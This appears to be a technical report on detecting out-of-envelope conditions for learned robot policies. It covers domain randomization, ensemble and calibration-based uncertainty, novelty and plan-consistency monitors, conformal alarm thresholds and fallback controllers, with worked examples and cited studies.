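# Runtime detection of out-of-envelope conditions and fallback controllers for learned robot policies

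## Learned robot policies and the limits of their training conditions

A learned robot policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, the tilt of the body) into actions such as target angles for the motors. Engineers choose a network, training experience and a measure of success, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the robot does well on that experience. Robots now use such policies to walk, skate, fold clothes and push furniture. The policies can fail abruptly when the world differs from the training experience, and a heavy robot can cause harm when it falls over or keeps pushing. Engineers therefore run a monitor beside the policy, a program that computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After an alarm, a fallback controller takes over to stop the robot safely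 or return it to a safe state. The main difficulty is making the monitor and fallback controller work for failures that nobody anticipated, and determining whether they do.

### Two ways to train a policy

Walking robots mostly learn in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The simulated robot tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the robot's neural network to favor actions that scored higher. This takes far more trials than a physical robot would survive, so developers simulate thousands of copies at once. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses 4,096 copies on one graphics card.

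No simulator matches the world exactly. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the mismatch to physical effects that the simulator omits, to badly estimated parameters and to the discrete time steps of the numerical solver. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training in simulation while varying physical and visual parameters over chosen ranges. Write ξ for the parameters of one simulated world (masses, friction, delays, colours), p(ξ) for the distribution from which the developers draw them, θ for the policy's weights, and J(θ, ξ) for the total reward the policy can expect in that world. Ordinary training maximises J(θ, ξ) for a single ξ. Domain randomization maximises the average over all of them:

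J(θ) = E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

The policy then has to work for a whole family of worlds, and with luck the real one resembles a member of the family.

The developers of a hypothetical four-legged robot uniformly sampled the friction coefficient between foot and ground from 0.4 to 1.2 and the payload from 0 to 3 kg. Real projects choose similar ranges. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, gives foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and up to 3 kg of extra body mass.

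Suppose the robot now walks onto ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. On level ground, friction can speed up or slow down a body by at most μg, the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. That limit is 3.9 m/s² at the bottom of the training range and about 1 m/s² on the ice, so a braking step at 2 m/s², which was safe throughout training, makes the feet slide. The simulator can model friction this low, but the developers did not include it in training. A different problem arises if the robot carries a half-full tank with 2.5 kg of water on its back. The weight is within the training range, but the simulated payload was a rigid block, and no payload setting can reproduce the way water sloshes and pushes on the body a moment after each step.

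Developers can add a missing effect to the simulation, but only once they suspect it exists. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) already varied a four-legged robot's payload from −1 to 3 kg in training, and covered moving loads by adding a plate to the simulated robot's back that carried a loose cube of up to 8 kg. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues found in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) that their earlier simulator bent the two end joints of each finger by roughly the same amount, whereas on the real hand each joint's motion depends on the current positions of both. Performance improved significantly after they added simulated tendons and pulleys and recalibrated the model. In *Bridge the Gap* (2025), policies were tested on a real vibrating bridge, and those trained on oscillating simulated ground clearly outperformed those trained on rigid ground.

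A policy can also fail within the training ranges, because the formula scores average performance. Suppose the illustrative robot falls only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and payload is in the highest tenth. It then falls in one episode in a hundred, and preventing those falls would barely raise the score.

Robot arms more often learn from human demonstrations. Operators steer the robot through a task many times, and the network is trained to reproduce their actions from the same observations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists changes that still disrupt even the most capable of these policies, including changes in the shape and position of objects, lighting, the phrasing of an instruction, and incidental features of the scene. Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a position that no operator visited,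 where the next movement is likely to be worse. More data widens the range of conditions a policy can handle, but homes and offices keep changing, and Agia treats eventual failure as certain however much data is used. Demonstrations also lack the written list of ranges that comes with a simulation, so nobody can say exactly where their coverage ends.

### Envelope, competence and recovery

This report distinguishes three sets that are easily confused. The *training envelope* is the set of conditions that the training data or simulations covered. The *competence region* is the set of conditions in which the policy succeeds at its task. The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which a particular fallback controller can still avoid failure, and any state outside it is irrecoverable for that controller. Because a state includes the robot's speed and posture, the sets must be compared over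 whole situations, meaning the conditions plus what the robot is doing at that instant.

Suppose the example robot also trained on stairs, and its fallback folds the legs and lowers the belly to the ground. Four hypothetical situations show how the sets differ.

| Situation | Training envelope | Competence region | Recoverable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting on dry concrete, 5 kg strapped down tight | outside | inside | inside |
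| Turning at full speed, friction 0.42, payload 2.9 kg | inside | outside | outside |
| Standing still on ice | outside | outside | inside |
| Halfway down a staircase, no payload | inside | inside | outside |

For any two of the sets, each includes a situation that the other excludes, so none need contain another. The policy works well on the staircase, but if a false alarm triggers the fallback there, the fallback makes the robot fall.

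A learned policy can still work when several parameters are outside their training ranges. *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (Temesgen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, trained to push objects of 2 to 8 kg at friction coefficients of 0.6 to 1.2. Its success rate fell from 77.0% to 36.4% on cuboids of 8 to 18 kg with friction still in the training range, but was 69.2% on equally heavy cuboids that also had an off-centre weight and friction below the training range. This is because the robot has to overcome a friction force of μmg to slide an object, and the largest such force in training was about 94 N (1.2 × 8 kg × 9.81 m/s²). The policy failed to move 0.5% of objects that needed less than 90 N, and 64 to 88% of those that needed more than 120 N. A 16 kg box at friction 0.3 is outside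 both training ranges but needs only 47 N, which is well within the policy's competence as far as pushing force goes. A check of each parameter against its own range would stop the robot unnecessarily in this case.

The distinction between envelope and competence comes partly from work on image classifiers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) separates the "in-distribution domain" from the "model scope", the inputs on which a network is right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds the conditions for which designers intended the system, which can also differ from the training data. In a public dataset for spotting runways from a landing aircraft, only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the intended conditions. Neither scheme includes a recoverable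 set, which matters for robots because, unlike a classifier that rejects an image, a robot is still moving after it rejects its policy's action.

### Unfamiliar conditions and actual failures

A robot policy can cope or fail in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which gives four cases. The research literature calls conditions that differ from those of training out-of-distribution (OOD). A novelty alarm, which fires whenever conditions are OOD, is correct when the robot is about to fail in unfamiliar conditions and when it copes in familiar ones. But even if the alarm detects novelty perfectly, it fires needlessly when the robot copes in unfamiliar conditions and stays silent when the robot is about to fail in familiar ones.

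All four cases appear in one experiment by Dao, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads*. They trained the two-legged robot Cassie to walk in simulation with no load, then attached loads absent from its training and tested it on 5,000 sets of speed and turning commands. A fall counted as failure. The counts below are calculated from their pass rates, and the last column shows what a flawless novelty alarm would have done.

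| Load | Walked on | Fell | Flawless novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (familiar) | 4,892 | 108 | silent throughout, misses 108 falls |
| Jug of sloshing water | 4,873 | 127 | fires throughout, 4,873 times needlessly |
| Pole with a swinging 5 kg weight at each end | 7 | 4,993 | fires throughout, 7 times needlessly |

Water and hanging weights both move on their own, and it took the trial to show that Cassie could walk with only one of them. The water was modeled as a weight on springs, so a real tank might give a different result. Even policies trained with loads did much worse on the physical robot than in simulation (0.8 m/s at best with the hanging weights, against 2.5 m/s), and Dao and colleagues concluded that randomization "is not enough for more dynamic tasks like carrying loads".

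Learned policies also often cope with unfamiliar conditions on hardware. The policy in *ManyQuadrupeds* (2023), trained without loads or domain randomization, kept a small four-legged robot trotting while it carried 15 kg, 125% of its nominal mass. The humanoid in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) skated on padded mats and uneven floors that its simulator had never included. An alarm during any of these runs would have been unnecessary because the policy was still working.

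In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) found that two detectors of unfamiliar observations raised false alarms on 42% and 46% of successful runs. One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second warning sign. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) fires only if the observations look unusual and the policy's proposed actions are also widely scattered, and it still predicted 91% of failures.

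Failures under familiar conditions are harder to deal with, because better novelty detection does not catch them. In the pushing experiment, 23% of cuboids from within the training ranges missed the goal. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers. In most experiments where the test images showed entirely new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or pixelated.

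### From the alarm to the fallback

In the common architecture, the policy and the monitor run in a loop. The policy reads the sensors and proposes an action, typically 50 times a second on a walking robot. The monitor computes a score from the observations, from signals inside the policy or from the robot's measured motion, and compares it with a threshold. Some designs wait for several crossings in a row so that a single noisy reading does not stop the robot. In *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a human expert takes over a two-armed robot after a set number of consecutive crossings. In other systems, the fallback is a program that makes the robot brake, crouch or hold still. Control engineers call the pairing of an untrusted controller with a trusted backup the Simplex design. A safety filter instead checks every proposed action and changes or replaces any that would lead to an unsafe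 state.

A *missed detection* is a failure that occurs without an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a normal step or run, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of normal steps or runs that trigger one. The unit matters because a low rate per step can still produce frequent alarms. At 50 steps a second, a monitor that errs on 0.1% of normal steps raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Agia counts by runs, so the monitor is correct if it raises an alarm at any point in a failing run or raises none during a successful one. An alarm just before a crash therefore counts as a detection, and the time of the alarm has to be recorded separately. Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary runs, but as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out, they have no representative sample of unknown conditions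 on which to measure missed detections.

Many studies report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three abnormal runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three normal runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the abnormal run scores higher in eight of the nine pairings and the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it depends on what counts as abnormal and can depend as much on the choice of disturbances as on the detector. On the Cassie runs with no load and with the water jug, an alarm that scores 1 for any load and 0 for none has an AUROC of 1 if "abnormal" means that the robot carried a load, but 0.52 if it means that the robot fell. With the swinging weights in place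 of the jug, the same alarm reaches 0.99 on falls.

AUROC also doesn't measure how long the alarm takes. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, also examines latency and false positives. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the abnormal condition to the alarm, and *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the failure that would follow without intervention. Suppose the illustrative robot trots onto the ice at time zero. The monitor's score crosses the threshold after 0.25 seconds, the alarm follows after a 0.1-second confirmation period, and the robot would hit the ground at 0.9 seconds. The detection delay is 0.35 seconds and the lead time is 0.55 seconds. Even if the robot needs only 0.4 seconds to fold its legs, this lead time may be too short, because a fall usually becomes unavoidable some time before the robot hits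 the ground.

A rescue succeeds only if the alarm fires, the robot is still in the recoverable set when it fires, and the fallback works in the conditions that caused the alarm. The chances multiply, so if a monitor catches 95% of failures, 90% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then works in 80% of cases, the system saves about 68% of the runs that would have failed. If ice caused the alarm, the 80% has to come from trials on ice, because a crouch that works 99 times in 100 on dry concrete depends on the grip that the feet have just lost.

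## Model uncertainty as a warning, and how it loses calibration under changed conditions

A monitor needs a score that rises before the robot fails. One candidate is the uncertainty of the network that outputs the actions, or of another that predicts their effects. The fallback controller could take over when this uncertainty is high. This works only if the score measures the right kind of uncertainty and stays calibrated when conditions change.

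### Noise and missing data

Suppose the example four-legged robot has a network that predicts how much the next braking step will slow its body. Loose gravel shifts differently under every step, so the prediction will often be somewhat wrong, however much gravel the training included. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the noise inherent in a task. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of training data, and more data could reduce it. The robot's uncertainty about ice is epistemic because the developers never simulated friction below 0.4, and training on simulated ice would remove much of it.

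A monitor for unfamiliar conditions needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because noise can be large when nothing is wrong. If human operators steered a robot arm to the left of a cup in half of the demonstrations and to the right in the other half, the next action is hard to predict even though both routes work.

A network can learn to estimate noise by outputting two numbers, a prediction μ and a variance σ². Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a network by minimising this loss for each measured value y:

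½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The fraction penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the logarithm penalises one that is too large. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.0 with σ² = 1 and 1.5 with σ² = 16. It is lowest, at 1.2, with σ² = 4, the square of the error. Over many steps on gravel, the network learns the typical squared error there. It was never trained on ice, so its variance there is as much a guess as its prediction.

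### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A *deep ensemble* estimates the epistemic part by training several networks on the same task and measuring how far apart their predictions are. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Each member trains on the whole dataset, and the members differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. Plentiful data push all members towards similar answers. Where data are missing, little constrains the members and they can drift apart. If member m outputs μₘ and σₘ², and μ̄ is the average prediction of all M members, the variance of the combined prediction is

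V = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄²

and rearranging gives

V = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances estimates the noise, and the spread of their predictions around the mean μ̄ estimates the epistemic uncertainty. *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026), for example, splits the uncertainty of four networks this way.

Suppose three networks predict that braking on concrete will slow the robot by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s², each with a noise variance of 0.04. The spread, measured as the variance between the three predictions, is 0.007, well below the noise. On ice they predict 0.8, 2.0 and 2.6 m/s² with the same noise variances, and the spread rises to 0.56. A monitor with a spread threshold of 0.1 would raise an alarm. The same method works for an ensemble of policies, with proposed actions in place of predicted motion.

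Five networks need five times the memory and computation of one. *Dropout sampling* avoids the extra memory by using a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it after training. In dropout sampling, they keep it on and run the same observation through the network many times, with a different random selection switched off each time. The spread of the outputs is the measure of uncertainty. The repeated runs take time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used 128 runs per photograph, while a robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision. The spread also depends on the share of units switched off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that if developers set this share without reference to the training data, the spread cannot properly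 represent the uncertainty that remains given that data.

### Calibration and ranking

Many models also report a confidence between 0 and 1. *Calibration* is the agreement between this confidence and how often the model is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define perfect calibration for a robot as

P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c

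The robot should then succeed in 80% of the runs for which it reports a confidence of 80%. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts N runs into bins by confidence. If bin k holds nₖ runs with an average confidence of cₖ and a success rate of sₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |sₖ − cₖ|

In the following made-up example, a policy reports the same confidences on a dry floor and on a wet one.

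| Runs | Confidence | Successes, dry floor | Successes, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| 40 | 0.70 | 22 (55%) | 4 (10%) |

On the dry floor the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. On the wet floor it is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.45, so the confidences are badly wrong as probabilities. But failures still tend to have lower confidence than successes, and the AUROC for picking out failures barely changes, from 0.73 on the dry floor to 0.75 on the wet one.

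A model can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish successes from failures. If it reported the overall success rate, 0.76, for every run on the dry floor, it would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same result on simulated robot-arm tasks, where a constant prediction had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.500. Their method, which scores how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations, had a worse ECE of 0.062 but an AUROC of 0.876. In a further simulation, they gave expert help to the 10% of runs with the highest risk scores, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. They chose the high-risk runs using all the scores from each complete run, so a live monitor would have less information.

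An alarm with a threshold depends on ranking, but good ranking does not keep it reliable when conditions change. If the alarm in the floor example fires whenever confidence is below 0.8, it fires on 40 of every 100 runs on either floor, but misses 6 failures on the dry floor and 24 on the wet one. Conformal thresholds don't require calibrated probabilities, but they are also set using runs under normal conditions.

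### Why a correction fitted on normal data fails

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and long training can make this worse. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of image and language models was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

The most common correction is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a number T:

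pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two options score 4 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.95 at temperature T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The model's choice stays the same. Developers pick the T that best fits the outcomes on a held-out set of normal data and leave it fixed.

T therefore carries no information about conditions absent from that set. If an unfamiliar image also produces scores of 4 and 1, the corrected confidence is still 0.82, whether the model is right on 82% of such images or 20%.

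Ovadia and colleagues showed the effect on a large scale in 2019. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile in the table.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 |
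| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped with mild distortions but much less with severe ones. Ensembles performed best, and five members gave most of the benefit. When the data changed in an ad-click prediction task, temperature scaling made the probabilities less accurate than no correction.

Results on artificial distortions may not carry over to natural changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested eight tasks with natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles were again among the most effective methods. For single networks, calibration under the changed conditions improved when the data used to fit the correction included some unfamiliar material, in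 this case about one unrelated picture of a texture for every ten normal images. However, this addition often worsened calibration on normal images and often harmed ensembles.

Temperature scaling did not improve calibration in a harder test from August 2026. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images after fitting the temperature on 400 clean ones. At the third of five cloud levels, the average accuracy of 16 networks had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For general-purpose networks, the figures were 0.241 and 0.251. Ensembles reduced calibration error only partly, and for one network they increased it under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with built-in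 uncertainty, roughly halved calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Confidence also became less useful for ranking predictions. Discarding the least confident 10% should raise the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this happened because the internal features of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed little when the image was corrupted, which kept confidence high. Their evidence for this is a correlation across networks, with at least one clear exception.

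In the image studies, a classifier labels still images, and its labels do not affect the next image. A robot's actions change what it observes next, so the ECE figures do not transfer to robot policies. The flaw in temperature scaling does transfer, because a fixed T does not adjust when conditions change, whether the change is a new floor or a new cloud.

### Measurements on robot policies

Zollo and Zemel measured calibration in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They tested 22 combinations of model and task suite in simulation, with 500 runs per suite, and used the average probability of the selected action components as the measure of confidence. In the six combinations they tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or got worse. The confidence concerns the next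 movement, so it can stay high after the task can no longer succeed, such as when the arm has irreversibly knocked over a bottle.

Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40%. That removes some sensitivity to wording, but it adds no information about the floor, the lighting or the objects. Nearly all the tests used conditions similar to training, and Zollo and Zemel leave unfamiliar conditions and real robots to future work.

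Huang and colleagues tested changed layouts, cameras, lighting and objects in simulation and reported low average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.020 to 0.043, but before each test they refitted their correction on labelled runs from the changed task suite. Developers can evidently repair calibration when they have successes and failures from the new conditions, but they have no such runs for a condition that nobody anticipated. Even after refitting, the results for one policy under changed lighting suggested a few failures at very high confidence. On a physical arm, the average ECE over three tasks and 151 runs was 0.104. It was highest, at 0.158, for towel folding, where the arm succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts. Neither study measured how a correction fitted on normal runs performs under changed conditions.

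### When every member is wrong

An ensemble can agree on a wrong action. Suppose five networks on the illustrative robot receive only joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt. Until a foot slips, these readings can be the same on ice as on concrete. In that case, all five networks predict normal braking, which the ice cannot provide. No uncertainty estimate computed from those readings alone could give a warning before the slip.

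Ensemble members can also share an error after the readings have changed. Five networks trained only on rigid payloads may all predict the same wrong motion for a tank of sloshing water. Different starting weights do not correct a mistake in the simulator. Low disagreement shows that training led the members to the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

Ensemble members are more likely to agree when they share a large pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) explains that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle on closely related solutions, so combining them helps less than combining networks trained from scratch. This matters for robot arms because developers often fine-tune such models for a particular task. In the satellite study, the members of each ensemble could differ even less, because they were five small output layers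 on top of one frozen network. The weak results of those ensembles are therefore little evidence about ensembles of fully separate networks.

Developers can try to make an ensemble's members more diverse by training each one on a random resample of the data, but each member then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results this way. Zhou and colleagues instead pair a large network with a much smaller one, often of a different design. This adds about 10–20% to the computation, and on image tasks the pair nearly always separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network alone. Neither approach adds data from conditions missing from the training set.

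Ensembles can still give a useful warning when their probabilities are wrong. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. Ensembles still had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and on text, only they were consistently less certain about unfamiliar discussion topics than about familiar ones. These results may not carry over to robots. In tests of TAIL-Safe, a safety system for learned robot policies, ensemble disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. Developers who want to use disagreement as an alarm need to check how well it separates failures from successes on their own robot.

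## Detecting unfamiliar observations and inconsistent actions

Developers can also build a monitor from a record of successful runs. The monitor measures how far the robot's observations, or the actions its policy proposes, differ from that record. Building it requires no examples of failure, so the method helps with failures that nobody anticipated.

### Scores for unfamiliar observations

Most of these monitors work on *features*, the list of numbers into which the policy's network condenses an observation. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new list of features z lies from the average μ over familiar data, allowing for the way the features normally vary together:

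d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ contains how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose two features of the example four-legged robot are stride length and speed, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9 because longer strides normally make the robot faster. If both are 2 above average, d² is 4.2. If stride length is 2 above average and speed is 2 below, d² is 80, although each feature is just as far from its average as before. Long strides at low speed could mean that the feet are slipping.

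Mahalanobis distance treats familiar observations as a single cloud around one average. A *density estimate*, which is a learned model of how probable each observation is among successful runs, can follow a more complicated shape. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a network to transform familiar observations into noise with a bell-curve distribution. Their monitor applies the same transformation to each new observation and scores it by the squared length of the result, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

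*Reconstruction error* measures how poorly a network rebuilds an observation after compressing it into a few numbers. Developers train the network only on familiar data, so a high error suggests the observation is unfamiliar. They can score actions the same way. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. Reconstruction error caught only 37% of failures, but a variant that also compared successive plans caught 92%.

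*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The target network g keeps its random starting weights, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network f learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The score is the size of its error:

s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The outputs of g are arbitrary, but f has learned to match them only for observations like those in the successful runs. On other observations f is usually wrong, much as the members of an ensemble tend to disagree where they have no data. If f happens to match g on an unfamiliar observation, the monitor does not flag it.

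### Whether novelty coincides with failure

Agia and colleagues tested three monitors that compared features with those from familiar runs. In the box-closing task, all three flagged every run with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, even though the policy succeeded in 41% of those runs. A similar monitor did well on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, where unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure.

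In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) isolated the effect of the image on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. They ran it on five simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 100 runs per condition and the same starting positions. Only the image sent to the policy changed, while the physics and the success rule stayed the same. The robot's path could still diverge once the policy acted on a different image.

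| Image | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57 | 43 |
| Partly covered by a black rectangle | 17 | 83 |
| Colours rescaled | 100 | 0 |

Mahato and Ren did not run a novelty detector, but their counts show how a perfect detector of altered images would have performed. Over the 300 runs, it would have caught 83 of 126 failures (66%) and fired on 117 of 174 successes (67%), so it would have predicted failure no better than chance. The policy succeeded in every run with rescaled colours, which is odd because it did worse on unaltered images, and Mahato and Ren do not explain this. Without those runs, false alarms would fall to 17 of 74 successes (23%), but the detector would still miss all 43 failures on unaltered images. They tested only one policy with one random seed, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

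### Scattered and inconsistent plans

Many robot-arm policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Their planning is partly random, so one observation can lead to different plans. A monitor can measure how much the possible plans vary at one moment, or how much each new plan conflicts with the previous one.

Variance is a poor measure of scatter. Suppose a monitor samples ten plans for reaching around a cup. Five put the hand 9 cm to the left and five put it 9 cm to the right, and both routes work. The variance is 81 cm². If the plans instead fall at 2 cm intervals from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, some of them hit the cup, yet the variance is only 33 cm². *Entropy* ranks the two cases correctly. The monitor sorts the plans into bins and, with pᵢ as the share of plans in bin i, computes

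E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With bins 2 cm wide, the entropy is 0.69 for the two clear routes and 2.30 for the even scatter.

Successive plans can contradict each other because they overlap. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, its next plan covers the remaining 8 steps again. Agia and colleagues sample a batch of plans each time and measure the statistical distance D between the old and new batches over the shared steps. They add up these distances during the run,

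η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

This consistency check is half of their system, Sentinel, which introduced a distinction between two types of failure. In an *erratic failure*, the policy keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a *task progression failure*, the policy acts consistently but does not complete the task, perhaps because the robot has stalled or put an object in the wrong place. Consistency scores cannot catch this second type, so Sentinel also sends video of the run to a vision-language model and asks it whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, the model used in some tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they consider a stalled robot less urgent than an erratic one.

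The consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures in the box-closing task and raised no alarm on 94% of successes. When changed conditions mainly caused task progression failures, it caught only 44% of failures, while the full system caught 93%. Agia and colleagues also tested ten failed and ten successful runs on a physical robot pushing a chair. The consistency check caught eight failures, the video model caught nine, and a check based on the variance of the policy's output caught only six. Together, the consistency check and video model caught all ten with one false alarm, and their combined alarm came 9.6 seconds into a run on average.

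Adding up the distances can give failed runs higher totals even when their plans are no less consistent, because failed runs often last longer than successful ones. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, accumulated scores worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted far longer, and they raised alarms late. Xu and colleagues found that in nearly all their simulated tests, the consistency check raised its alarm only after the average successful run had finished. A simple time limit could give the same warning by then.

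### Conformal thresholds

A *conformal threshold* comes from the ranked scores of successful runs. Developers collect n such runs and record the highest score in each, because a single crossing is enough to raise an alarm. They sort these n values from smallest to largest and, for a target false alarm rate δ, use the value at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successful runs and a target of 5%, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

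This works because the score of a new successful run from the same conditions as the other 50 is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, whatever the score measures. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes the 50th or 51st place, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th smallest score as the threshold would raise the probability to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

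The guarantee applies to whole runs and holds on average over all the sets of 50 runs that the developers might have collected. Some sets contain unusually low scores by chance. If the runs are independent, about 28% of all sets of 50 give a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a 5% rate, because even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores guarantees only 1/11, or 9.1%. The Sentinel study and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* each had only ten runs available for their physical robots.

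Scores often rise and fall during a task, so some monitors vary the threshold over time. Xu and colleagues set it by taking the average score at each moment and adding a margin wide enough that the target fraction of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. Setting a separate 95% limit at each step does not give the same guarantee, because a successful run has another chance to cross the limit at every step.

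All of this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful when the robot meets something new. On physical robot arms, Xu and colleagues set thresholds using familiar towels, then tested the monitors on crumpled or differently coloured ones. Some monitors flagged every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set on successful runs from the changed conditions worked better, but, as with refitted confidences, those runs must be collected in advance.

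The guarantee bounds false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and fired at random on 5% of runs would meet a 5% false-alarm target while missing 95% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee on detection would also require failed runs for calibration. Those failures would have to resemble future ones.

### One score or two

FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, computes one score at each step and compares it with a time-varying threshold. They tested nine scores, including their density estimate, random network distillation, Sentinel's consistency check and a method that measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations. The four simulated tasks included placing a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and in some runs the camera jumped 10 cm upwards partway through. On hardware, two arms folded a towel or cleaned up a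 spill. In some towel runs, a person pulled the towel out of position.

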